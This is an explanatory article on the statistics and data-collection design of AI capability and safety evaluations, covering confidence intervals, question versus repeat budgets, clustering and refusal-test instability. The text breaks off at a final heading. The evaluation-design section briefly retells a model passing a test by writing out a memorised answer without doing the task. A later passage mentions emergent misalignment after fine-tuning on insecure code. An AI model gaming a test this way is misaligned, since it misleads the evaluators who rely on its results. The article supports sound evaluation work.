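# Designing Data Collection for AI Safety Evaluations

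## What an evaluation collects, and why the plan comes before the analysis

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks, records what the system does and scores it, usually to inform a decision. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and governments run them to judge risks, such as a model helping with cyberattacks. Evaluators create their own data by choosing the questions, how often to ask each one and what to record, and all later statistics depend on those choices.

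Most of the systems under test are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how text tends to continue. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 97% as the first word and "Sure" 3%, about three answers in a hundred will begin with "Sure", and they may continue very differently from the rest. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and setting it to zero removes the deliberate randomness. Answers can still differ from run to run, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International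 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

A prompt is the text the system receives. A task is a piece of work with a rule for success, such as repairing a faulty program. An attempt is one run of a system on one prompt or task, with one recorded outcome. The per-prompt rate is the probability that an attempt on a fixed prompt produces a certain kind of answer. For work that takes many steps, evaluators put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A grader then scores each output. The grader can be a person, a program that checks for an exact answer, or a second language model that follows a written marking scheme.

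A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something harmful, or help a person do it, when pushed to its best performance. A safety evaluation tests how the system tends to behave, for example whether it refuses harmful requests, though many writers use "safety evaluation" for both. In a capability test, a refusal hides the ability that evaluators want to measure, so they use elicitation, which means reworking prompts, adding tools or allowing more attempts until the system shows what it can do. A refusal test measures whether the system refuses, so an evaluator who rewrites the prompt until the system complies is no longer measuring its response to the original request.

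### From a decision to a record

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start from the decision that a test is supposed to inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official first decides which attackers to consider, and picks developers who already work at the plant. That choice narrows the abilities to test. Insiders already know the target, so skill at scouting it from outside matters much less than the ability to move between machines inside the network while still being able to run malicious code. The last step is to set a threshold, which the system crosses if its code spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold during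 design, because a dispute about it does far more harm once the results are in.

The ten percent threshold is ambiguous. A system that always succeeds on one network in ten and never on the other nine would meet it, and so would a system that succeeds in one attempt in ten on every network. The second system is probably more dangerous, because an attacker who can keep trying will get through almost anywhere. To distinguish the two, the evaluator has to write down a target quantity (statisticians say "estimand"), which is the exact number the evaluation should estimate, including the population of prompts or tasks it refers to. In the official's case, it might be the chance of success in a single attempt, averaged over all plant networks in the country that meet the current security standard.

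Once the population is written down, the evaluator needs a sample from it. Few evaluators draw one at random. They mostly use existing tasks, which can be a poor match for the population. For example, Gekker and colleagues point out that several groups have measured hacking ability with a student security competition in which some puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze, have little to do with security. Another problem is selection, which occurs when the process that determines which prompts, tasks or people enter the data is related to the outcome. An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that a computer can mark, for instance, may end up with the ones that are easiest for AI systems.

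A task's score also depends on how its attempts are combined. If a system succeeds in 10% of attempts at a task and gets ten attempts, its expected average score is 10%. It passes about 65% of the time if one success is enough (a rule known as pass@10), and almost never if most attempts must succeed. All three numbers are valid, but they estimate different things. An evaluator who stored the outcome of every attempt can calculate all of them afterwards, while one who stored only "passed" or "failed" for the task has only the result of whichever rule the software applied.

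The record can also show that a model passed a test without doing the task. Gekker and colleagues retell a case in which a model had to extract a hidden string from a file. It wrote out a command and the command's expected output, including the correct string, without accessing the file. The challenge had evidently been in its training data. A table of passes and fails would show an ordinary success, and only the transcript shows otherwise. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and of any grading model's work, along with the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all settings.

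Official guidance follows the same order. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft starts with objectives and the choice of benchmarks (ready-made sets of test questions), then covers running the test, and ends with analysis and reporting. It is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges cannot meet every evaluation objective. NIST released a second draft, AI 200-2, in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own objectives.

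The International Network's guide builds on AI 800-2 and is stricter about what must happen before the first real run. It recommends preregistration, meaning here that evaluators write, review and approve the experiment plans and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. It also recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five tasks for first explorations, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only once, for the score they report. Without the split, an evaluator can tune a prompt to the quirks of particular tasks and then report the result as the system's general ability. The guide lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

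### How far to trust a number

Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 70, and the tasks are a random sample from a large pool. Another sample of 100 would have given a somewhat different success rate. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a proportion p from n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 4.6 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side of the result, from 61% to 79%. If many evaluators repeated this process, about 95% of their intervals would contain the system's true success rate on the pool.

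Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many tasks. The three-way split therefore makes the final score less precise. If the true rate is 50%, an evaluator who holds back 25 of 100 tasks for the final score has a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for all 100. (The International Network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more.) The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but they often come in clusters of similar tasks, such as ten questions about one passage of text. If the tasks within each cluster are very similar, a hundred tasks in ten clusters can provide little more information than ten independent ones, and the formula then gives a standard error that is too small.

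Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Say one system truly solves 70% of a pool of tasks and another 80%, and an evaluator tries each on its own random sample of 100. The usual significance test will detect the difference only a little more than one time in three. Raising the power to 80% takes about 300 tasks per system. Power is worth calculating before the runs, while the number of tasks can still be changed. An evaluator who skips the calculation may use too few tasks to have much chance of detecting a real difference, find no significant result, and conclude that the systems are equally good.

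### Fisher's plots

The theory of planning experiments in this way came out of agriculture. In 1919 the statistician Ronald Fisher joined Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, whose director wanted to know whether more could be learned from its old records. Speed (1990) observes in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* that Fisher worked out his principles partly by analysing experiments other people had designed. Fisher set out these principles in a paper for farmers and field workers.

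Fisher's *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) asks how to interpret a 10% higher yield from an acre with manure than from a similar acre without it. The answer depends on how much the yields of two acres differ under the same treatment, which can be estimated from old records but not from a single pair of acres. Fisher calculated that if ten earlier years of equal treatment gave a standard error of 3%, any difference beyond about 6.7% would be significant, so the 10% difference would be too. He then argued that a properly arranged experiment doesn't need old records, because it provides its own measure of error.

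Suppose an experimenter wants to test manure on sixteen small plots on a slope that gets wetter and richer towards the bottom. The experimenter manures eight plots and leaves eight alone. This is replication. It allows the experimenter to measure how much yields vary among plots treated alike, and an average over eight plots is steadier than a single yield. The experimenter also pairs each plot with its neighbour at the same height and compares yields only within pairs, which removes the effect of the slope. This is blocking, or "local control". A coin toss decides which plot in each pair gets the manure, which is randomisation. Without the coin, the experimenter might manure the sunnier plot every time and be unable to separate the effect of manure from that of sun, a problem called confounding. The coin tosses make all 2⁸ = 256 possible layouts equally likely. If manure had no effect, only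 one of these layouts would put the manured plot ahead in all eight pairs, so that result would be strong evidence that manure has an effect, and the calculation needs no assumption about the soil.

Fisher had two aims, greater precision and a valid estimate of the remaining error, and he later wrote that experimenters had somewhat confused the two. Blocking improves precision, and randomisation makes the error estimate valid. William Gosset, who published as "Student", maintained to the end of his life that certain carefully balanced layouts, used instead of randomisation, gained more in precision than they lost in theoretical validity. Speed thinks he was right about one such layout, which alternates strips of two crop varieties.

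In an AI evaluation, the prompts or tasks correspond to plots. The treatment corresponds to a factor, which is a condition the evaluator sets, such as the wording of the prompt, the scaffold or the effort budget. Running the same task under each condition is a form of blocking. The parallel is imperfect because a model can give a new answer each time it receives the same prompt, while a plot gives one yield a season.

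Speed makes a more serious criticism, which also applies to AI evaluations. Fisher's method estimates error only from the variation between plots in one field in one year. Yields often vary far more between years and between places, and that variation matters to a farmer deciding whether to buy manure. A thousand more plots in the same field would establish what manure did there that season but provide almost no information about the next season.

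### Two kinds of deficit

Fisher's best-known remark on planning is that consulting a statistician after an experiment is often just asking for a post-mortem: "He can perhaps say what the experiment died of." Fisher said this in the *Presidential Address* (1938) to the first session of the Indian Statistical Conference in Calcutta. Cook (2010) gives the usual wording. Cox (2017), in *Design of Experiments*, gives a looser version and calls the meeting a congress.

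The remark is too pessimistic about one problem, imprecision, because more data of the same kind reduces it. An evaluator, unlike a farmer, can often collect that data the same night.

If a system solves 14 of 20 randomly chosen tasks, its true success rate could plausibly lie between 48% and 86%. Testing it on another 480 tasks from the same pool would narrow that range to about four percentage points either side of the measured rate.

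With the other kind, the design cannot answer the question however much data of the same kind the evaluator adds.

If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can discover unknown security flaws and tests it on published flaws that were in its training data, even ten thousand attempts would not show whether the model discovered the flaws or remembered them. They would only measure its success rate precisely.

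The second example follows a case in Gekker and colleagues. *Errors of the Third Kind*, an essay on statistical consulting, calls such a result an error of the third kind, which is the right answer to the wrong problem. The statistics don't reveal the error, because the confidence interval narrows with each batch of attempts just as it would in a sound design. A null result, in which the behaviour the evaluator looked for never appears, can have either deficit.

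Fixing the second kind requires different data, and the fix can introduce a new mismatch. The evaluator in the example could switch to flaws too recent to be in the training data, but a model with internet access might look them up. Cutting off the internet prevents this, but then the test no longer resembles the situation of a real attacker, who is online. The evaluator needs a set of unpublished flaws in realistic software, and someone has to find or plant them before the first attempt.

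## A question benchmark: more questions or more answers to each

The simplest kind of evaluation is a question benchmark, where the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. An evaluator who can run 1,000 attempts can ask 1,000 questions once, 100 questions ten times each, or something in between. The best plan depends on how much a new question costs and which accuracy the evaluator wants to measure.

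### Where the variation comes from

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the n questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an infinite pool of similar questions. The goal is to estimate the model's average success rate over the whole pool.

Each question in the pool has its own per-prompt rate x, which is close to 1 for easy questions and close to 0 for hard ones. The variance of x, written Var(x), is the average squared distance of x from its mean, and it measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. Each answer adds noise because it scores 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. The variance of that noise, σ² = x(1 − x), is zero for a question the model always or never gets right and reaches its maximum of 1/4 for a question the model gets right half the time.

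If the evaluator averages K answers to the same question, the noise variance falls to σ²/K. The extra answers do nothing about Var(x), since a hard question stays hard however often the model attempts it. The two variances add up, and averaging over n independent questions divides the total by n:

Variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here E[σ²] is the average answer noise over the pool, and the standard error is the square root of the whole expression. With one answer per question, the standard error equals √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula for a simple proportion, so that formula already includes both kinds of variation.

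Miller works through a pool in which every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally common. The mean of x is then 1/2 and the mean of x² is 1/3, so Var(x) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The average answer noise is the mean of x − x², which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. An evaluator with 1,000 attempts gets these standard errors:

- 1,000 questions, once each: √((1/12 + 1/6)/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points
- 250 questions, four times each: √((1/12 + 1/24)/250), or 2.2 points
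- 100 questions, ten times each: √((1/12 + 1/60)/100), or 3.2 points

Asking each question once gives a more precise score, and it would also do so with other values of the two variances. If the total number of attempts nK is fixed, the variance of the score is (K × Var(x) + E[σ²])/nK, which grows with K unless all questions are equally hard. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as dividing the same number of calls between questions, prompt wordings and repeats according to how much variation came from each.

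Often, though, the evaluator is using a published benchmark and can't add questions. The only way to reduce the noise is then to collect more answers to each question, and the benefit of doing so shrinks quickly. In Miller's example, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

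For some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can get that whole reduction from a single call per question. If the model gives its choice in the first token, the evaluator can record the probability of the correct option instead of drawing an answer, which removes the answer noise entirely. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before they answer. (Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the same purpose, because that changes the system under test.)

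### What a new question costs

The comparison so far leaves out the cost of new questions. Someone has to write each question, check that its answer key is right and make sure that the model hasn't seen the question in training, while getting another answer from the model to an existing question may cost a few cents.

Suppose a question costs c_q and an answer costs c_a. A budget B then pays for n = B/(c_q + K × c_a) questions with K answers each. Putting this n into the variance formula gives

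(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) × (c_q + K × c_a) / B

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms, and only two of them depend on K. The term K × Var(x) × c_a grows with K, because money spent on repeats is no longer available for questions. The term E[σ²] × c_q/K shrinks with K. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the best number of answers per question:

K = √( (c_q × E[σ²]) / (c_a × Var(x)) )

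Suppose a question costs $50, an answer costs $1 and the budget is $6,000. In Miller's example E[σ²]/Var(x) is 2, so the best number of answers per question, K, is √(2 × 50) = 10. The evaluator can then buy 100 questions with ten answers each, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. With one answer each, the same budget buys 117 questions, and the standard error rises to 4.6 points. The exact value of K matters little near the optimum. Four answers to each of 111 questions give 3.4 points, and twenty answers to each of 85 give 3.3.

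Real benchmarks can have much less answer noise than Miller's example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the same formula for K and measure the quantities in it. They tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LetCode, a website that automatically checks solutions to programming exercises, and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems. The ratio of answer noise to question variance was therefore about 0.28 instead of 2. At $50 a question and $1 an answer, the best K would be about four. Unlimited repeats on the same problems would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 42% in Miller's example.

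Zhou and colleagues tested at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. They point out that repeated answers to each question would be more valuable at a higher temperature, or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

An evaluator can also repeat some questions more often than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats of selected tasks. The researchers tested it on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with 1,100 outputs from each of 16 model configurations. The method's confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of the 16, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

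### Accuracy on the benchmark or beyond it

All of these calculations assume that the evaluator wants to know how a model would perform on questions that aren't on the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

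For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so Var(x) drops out of the formula, leaving E[σ²]/(nK), which depends only on the total number of attempts. In Miller's example, 1,000 attempts give a standard error of 1.3 points whether the evaluator asks 1,000 questions once each, 250 four times or 100 ten times.

The three plans are equally precise only about the questions each of them includes. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions and the evaluator runs a random 250, the choice of those 250 matters again. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance for this case, in which Var(x) counts in proportion to the share of the benchmark that the evaluator leaves out. Applied to Miller's example, the standard errors in percentage points are:

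| Plan | All similar questions | Only the questions asked | A fixed list of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions once | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 250 questions four times | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 questions ten times | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

An evaluator who asks every question once can't calculate the 1.3, because a single pass or fail per question reveals only the sum of question variance and answer noise. With two answers per question, the evaluator can estimate E[σ²] as half the share of questions whose answers disagree, since two answers to a question with rate x disagree with probability 2x(1 − x). Zhou and colleagues consider this estimate the main reason to repeat problems on their benchmark, and recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem before spending the rest of the budget on new problems. *Position* (2025) gives similar advice about rephrasing, recommending at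 least three phrasings of each question to estimate the variance, then as many questions as the budget allows.

Keller and colleagues also propose a different way to estimate generalized accuracy, a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that each system has an ability and each question a difficulty, and that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the values on the right. Ability is a fixed unknown for each system. Difficulty is a "random effect", which means that the analyst treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its width from the data. The model is "mixed" because it contains both kinds of term.

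Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The mixed model gave about the same generalized accuracy as a plain average but with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, some of which the analyst can check against the data. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evidence that one model beats another on the benchmark may not be enough to show that it does so more generally.

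The mixed model can also separate question variance from answer noise for different kinds of task. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator planning a larger test should therefore expect repeating each question to help more on the logic task, but can learn this only from the individual answers, not the averages.

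Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, recommend that evaluators start with mixed models. They accept that Miller's formulas are statistically correct but call them "very myopic", because mixed models can also handle partial credit, several graders or several versions of a system. Their own example shows that the analysis can do little to make up for a small benchmark. They had three LLMs answer 25 questions about the programming language R three times each. Claude 4 Sonnet's odds of a better grade were 1.73 times those of GPT 4.1, but the 95% interval ran from 0.92 to 3.26, so the two may have been equally good.

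### Questions that share a passage

Miller's variance formula also assumes independent questions, so it can understate the error when questions come in clusters, such as several questions about the same passage in a reading test.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each question's score, then multiplies the two differences for each pair of questions about the same passage. These products tend to be positive if the model does well or badly on whole passages at a time. The squared clustered standard error is the sum of the products divided by n², plus the ordinary squared standard error.

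Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM is a set of school math problems translated into several languages. The last column of the table shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated from the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Equivalent independent questions |
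|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, yet its score is less precise by this measure. Writing questions about new passages would have made the score more precise than adding questions about the old ones. The ratios hold for the models Miller tested, and another model's errors might depend less on the passage.

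An analyst can make this correction only with a record of which passage each question belongs to. If the results file contains only 9,622 question numbers and scores, the analyst will calculate a standard error about a third of the correct size, and nothing in the file will show the mistake. Storing the passage label when building the dataset takes almost no effort. Miller also advises evaluators who estimate variances from a pilot to draw whole passages with all their questions, because questions scattered across passages would miss much of the similarity within each passage.

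Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. If each cluster has m members and the correlation between members is ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent observations, a factor called the design effect. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the five runs on a problem had a median correlation of 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 4. An analyst who treated a model's 495 runs (99 problems, five runs each) as independent would get an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems. The same interval would be about twice as wide as necessary for accuracy on these 99 problems, because the analyst would be counting lasting differences between problems as random noise.

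### Two models on the same questions

Evaluators often want to know which of two models is better, such as a new version and the last. If both models answer the same questions, evaluators can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and analyse the differences. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting cancels out this shared difficulty, just as comparing neighbouring plots cancelled out shared soil conditions in Fisher's field trials.

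Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 2 × Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where the covariance Cov(x_A, x_B) measures how far the two models' success rates rise and fall together across questions. If both models have rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no answer noise, pairing halves the variance without any extra attempts. Pairing requires each model's score on every question. If a developer has published only an average and a standard error, a later evaluator can still compare the two models, but only with the less precise unpaired method.

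The same quantities determine how large the benchmark should be. To detect a true difference of δ between the models with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

questions. Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' success rates, σ_A² and σ_B² are their average answer noise, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. With ω² = 1/9, as in the example above, and no answer noise, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

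That number is too low for models that give varying answers. With answer noise of 1/6 for each model and one answer per question, the formula gives almost 3,900 questions. Collecting ten answers per question reduces this to about 1,260 questions but more than triples the total number of answers. Miller also calculates the smallest difference an evaluator can reliably detect with a benchmark of 198 questions. It is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

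Repeated answers help more when comparing two models on the same questions than when estimating a single score, because pairing removes much of the question variance and leaves the answer noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both across many benchmarks and pairs of models, and found that answer noise is usually the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 11 points for significance when the models solve about half the problems. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

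This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repeats achieve little. Their 14% concerns the score of one model, where the differences between easy and hard problems dominate, while Wang looks at differences between models. Even with pairing, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard, using 99 problems and five runs each.

### Thirteen replicates of 36 tasks

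Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, reports an experiment in which most runs were repeats. It tested whether AI models edit code better when each requested change quotes the line it refers to than when they get a plain list of changes. Seven models each did 36 tasks in both formats, 13 times per format, mostly in July 2026. This produced 6,552 runs in total and 468 paired comparisons for each model.

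The 13 replicates of each task were very similar. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, the correlation within a task was 0.78 and the design effect about 10, so the 468 comparisons carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. For the correctness of qwen3-coder's answers, the correlation was 0.95, making the comparisons equivalent to about 38 independent ones. Lamberti therefore averages the replicates and bases his tests on the 36 tasks.

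He had done a power calculation beforehand, but it treated every pair of runs as independent. The result was two replicates, and he chose to run 13. He did not use a calculation to set the number of tasks. He writes that "more tasks, not more replicates, would raise" the study's power. The design could reliably detect an effect on qwen3-coder's correctness only if it was about 21 percentage points or larger.

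The limit is even stricter for the separate file sizes, with six tasks each. If the format made no difference, each task would be equally likely to favour either one, as with Fisher's coin tosses, and all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of winners would be equally likely. The same format wins all six tasks in two of those patterns, so the p-value can't go below 2/64, or 0.031. Correcting for testing six file sizes raises the minimum to 0.19, so no number of replicates could have produced a significant result for any single size.

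Replicates also can't expose a fault that they all share. The software that ran the five smaller models on Lamberti's own computer cut every prompt to 4,096 tokens, so on the largest files the instructions never reached the models. The same limit also cut some long answers short. Together, these problems affected 3,754 of 7,020 local runs. The fault was visible in the logs, which list exactly 4,096 prompt tokens for every local run on the two largest file sizes. Lamberti repeated the affected parts with a larger limit. In the corrected data, four of the five local models were correct significantly more often with quoted lines, compared with only one in the original data.

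### A sample of what?

The standard errors for unseen questions assume random sampling, but benchmark developers often take the questions that are easiest to get. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues, who found that 27% of the benchmarks used such convenience sampling at least in part. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems on LeetCode, and admit that their set is "a census of one window rather than a random draw". *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues more broadly that a benchmark score is rarely a good estimate of how a model performs on related real-world tasks.

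The choice of questions can shift a result by far more than the standard error. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) recalls that Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Collecting more answers to the eight questions could not have revealed this difference.

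Defenders of the standard error can reply that people generalise from benchmarks. According to *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, we almost never care about the particular questions, and we report the score because we expect it to hold for other questions. Wang allows only a few exceptions, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a specific open problem in mathematics. Anyone who reads "70% correct" as a fact about the model's ability assumes that the questions are representative. The standard error shows how uncertain the score would be even if that assumption were true. If random sampling alone could explain the gap between two models' scores, the gap is weak evidence of a difference in ability, and doubts about the choice of questions only make it weaker.

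The evaluator can also define a population to sample from. Lamberti generates his tasks from templates and limits his conclusions to the scripts those templates can generate. This makes his claim much easier to defend, but much narrower. Even then, he describes the 36 tasks as closely related rather than independent draws, and only 26 of the 129 comments in them have different wording. Zhou and colleagues instead report accuracy on their fixed set alongside the estimate for new problems, because measuring accuracy on the fixed set requires no assumption about a population.

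These replies justify using the standard error for planning and as a minimum for the uncertainty. They don't answer the complaint in *Line Goes Up?*, because the standard error doesn't include the difference between the benchmark and the work people want done. An evaluator worried about that difference would probably learn more from 50 questions by other authors, drawn from other sources, than from another thousand of the same kind.

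## Refusal tests repeated: what counts as a replicate when answers vary

With a fixed number of attempts, an evaluator usually gets the most precise average benchmark score by using as many different questions as possible. Refusal tests often follow the same plan, with one answer per prompt. That is enough to estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer overall, but not to tell whether the harmful answers come from a few prompts that nearly always elicit them or from many that occasionally do. A developer could fix the model's responses to a few prompts one by one, but couldn't do the same for a small risk spread across many.

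### Twenty answers to each request

In *The Instability of Safety* (2026, revised from a December 2025 paper), Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four fairly small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 answers. The five runs at each temperature differed only in the seed, a number that starts the software's random draws. Another language model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

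Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while every request about self-harm had at least 16 answers with the same label.

Larsen also estimated how often a single answer would mislead an evaluator. For Llama 3.1 8B, he treated the most common label among a prompt's 20 answers as the truth, then drew one of those 20 at random. The single answer matched the majority 92.5% of the time, so it misclassified about 7.5% of prompts (the paper's discussion section gives 7.6%). When he repeated this at fixed temperatures, using the majority of five answers as the truth, the single answer matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

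The chance that a random answer matches the majority is the majority's share of the 20 answers, so 92.5% is the average size of that majority. The remaining 7.5% is not an error in the model's overall refusal rate, which one answer per prompt gets right on average. The majority label is also an odd standard of truth for a safety test. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, the majority label is "refusal", and an evaluator who draws a compliant answer has made an "error" by Larsen's definition, even though that answer reveals a real danger that the majority vote hides.

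Larsen's 20 answers per prompt are five replicates of each of four conditions, because a replicate repeats the same condition. Pooling them mixes the effect of temperature with the randomness of the answers. Llama's label changed on 27.3% of prompts over all 20 answers, but on only 5.1% over the five answers at temperature zero and 23.6% over the five at temperature 1. These flip rates also depend on the number of answers. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, it has a 23% chance of showing both behaviours in five answers and a 64% chance in 20. Flip rates from studies that collected different numbers of answers per prompt therefore can't be compared.

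The judge also adds variation. The flip rate for the same Llama answers was 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku judged them and 32% when Llama 3.1 70B did. For the two models that both judges scored, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen used only the answers on which the judges agreed. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average over all four models from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some of the instability is clearly real, but the measured amount depends heavily on the scoring. Larsen could check this because he had kept the answers and their detailed labels.

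### Two models with the same score

Suppose that one model fails (gives a harmful answer) 0.1% of the time on every prompt. Call it the uniform model. Another model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Call it the concentrated model. An evaluator tests both on 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from a very large pool, and should expect these counts:

| | Uniform model | Concentrated model |
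|---|---|---|
| One answer each: prompts that fail | 10 | 10 |
| Two answers each: prompts that fail exactly once | 20 | 0 |
| Two answers each: prompts that fail twice | 0.01 | 10 |

With one answer per prompt, a randomly chosen prompt has a 0.001 chance of failing under either model, and the prompts are independent. Every possible set of results therefore has the same probability under both models, so no analysis can tell the models apart, even with a billion prompts.

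Collecting a second answer to each prompt quickly distinguishes the uniform model from the concentrated one. In the uniform model, each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, so both answers fail on one prompt in a million. In the concentrated model, any prompt that fails once fails again.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a prompt has failure rate p, the probability of exactly j failures in K independent answers is

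C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j)

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers fail. Multiplying out the brackets produces powers of p up to p^K and no higher. Averaged over all prompts, the probability therefore depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^K. Statisticians call these averages the first K moments of the distribution of per-prompt rates. The kth moment is the probability that k answers to a random prompt all fail, which is why k answers per prompt are enough to estimate it. K answers per prompt identify the first K moments, and they contain no other information about the distribution.

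Two answers per prompt are enough to estimate the average failure rate and the variance between prompts, but they may not distinguish very different models. Suppose that, out of 9,000 prompts, one model fails half the time on 180 (2%), while another always fails on 40 and fails one time in ten on a further 500 (6% in total). If the evaluator asks each prompt once, both models produce 90 failures on average. If the evaluator asks twice, both are expected to fail both times on 45 prompts. The difference appears with three answers, when the expected number of prompts that fail every time is 22.5 for the first model and 40.5 for the second.

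An evaluator can learn more about the rates than their first K moments only by adding assumptions, such as that the rates follow a particular smooth curve. The data can rule out some of these assumptions, but two curves with the same first K moments fit the data equally well.

### What more answers should change

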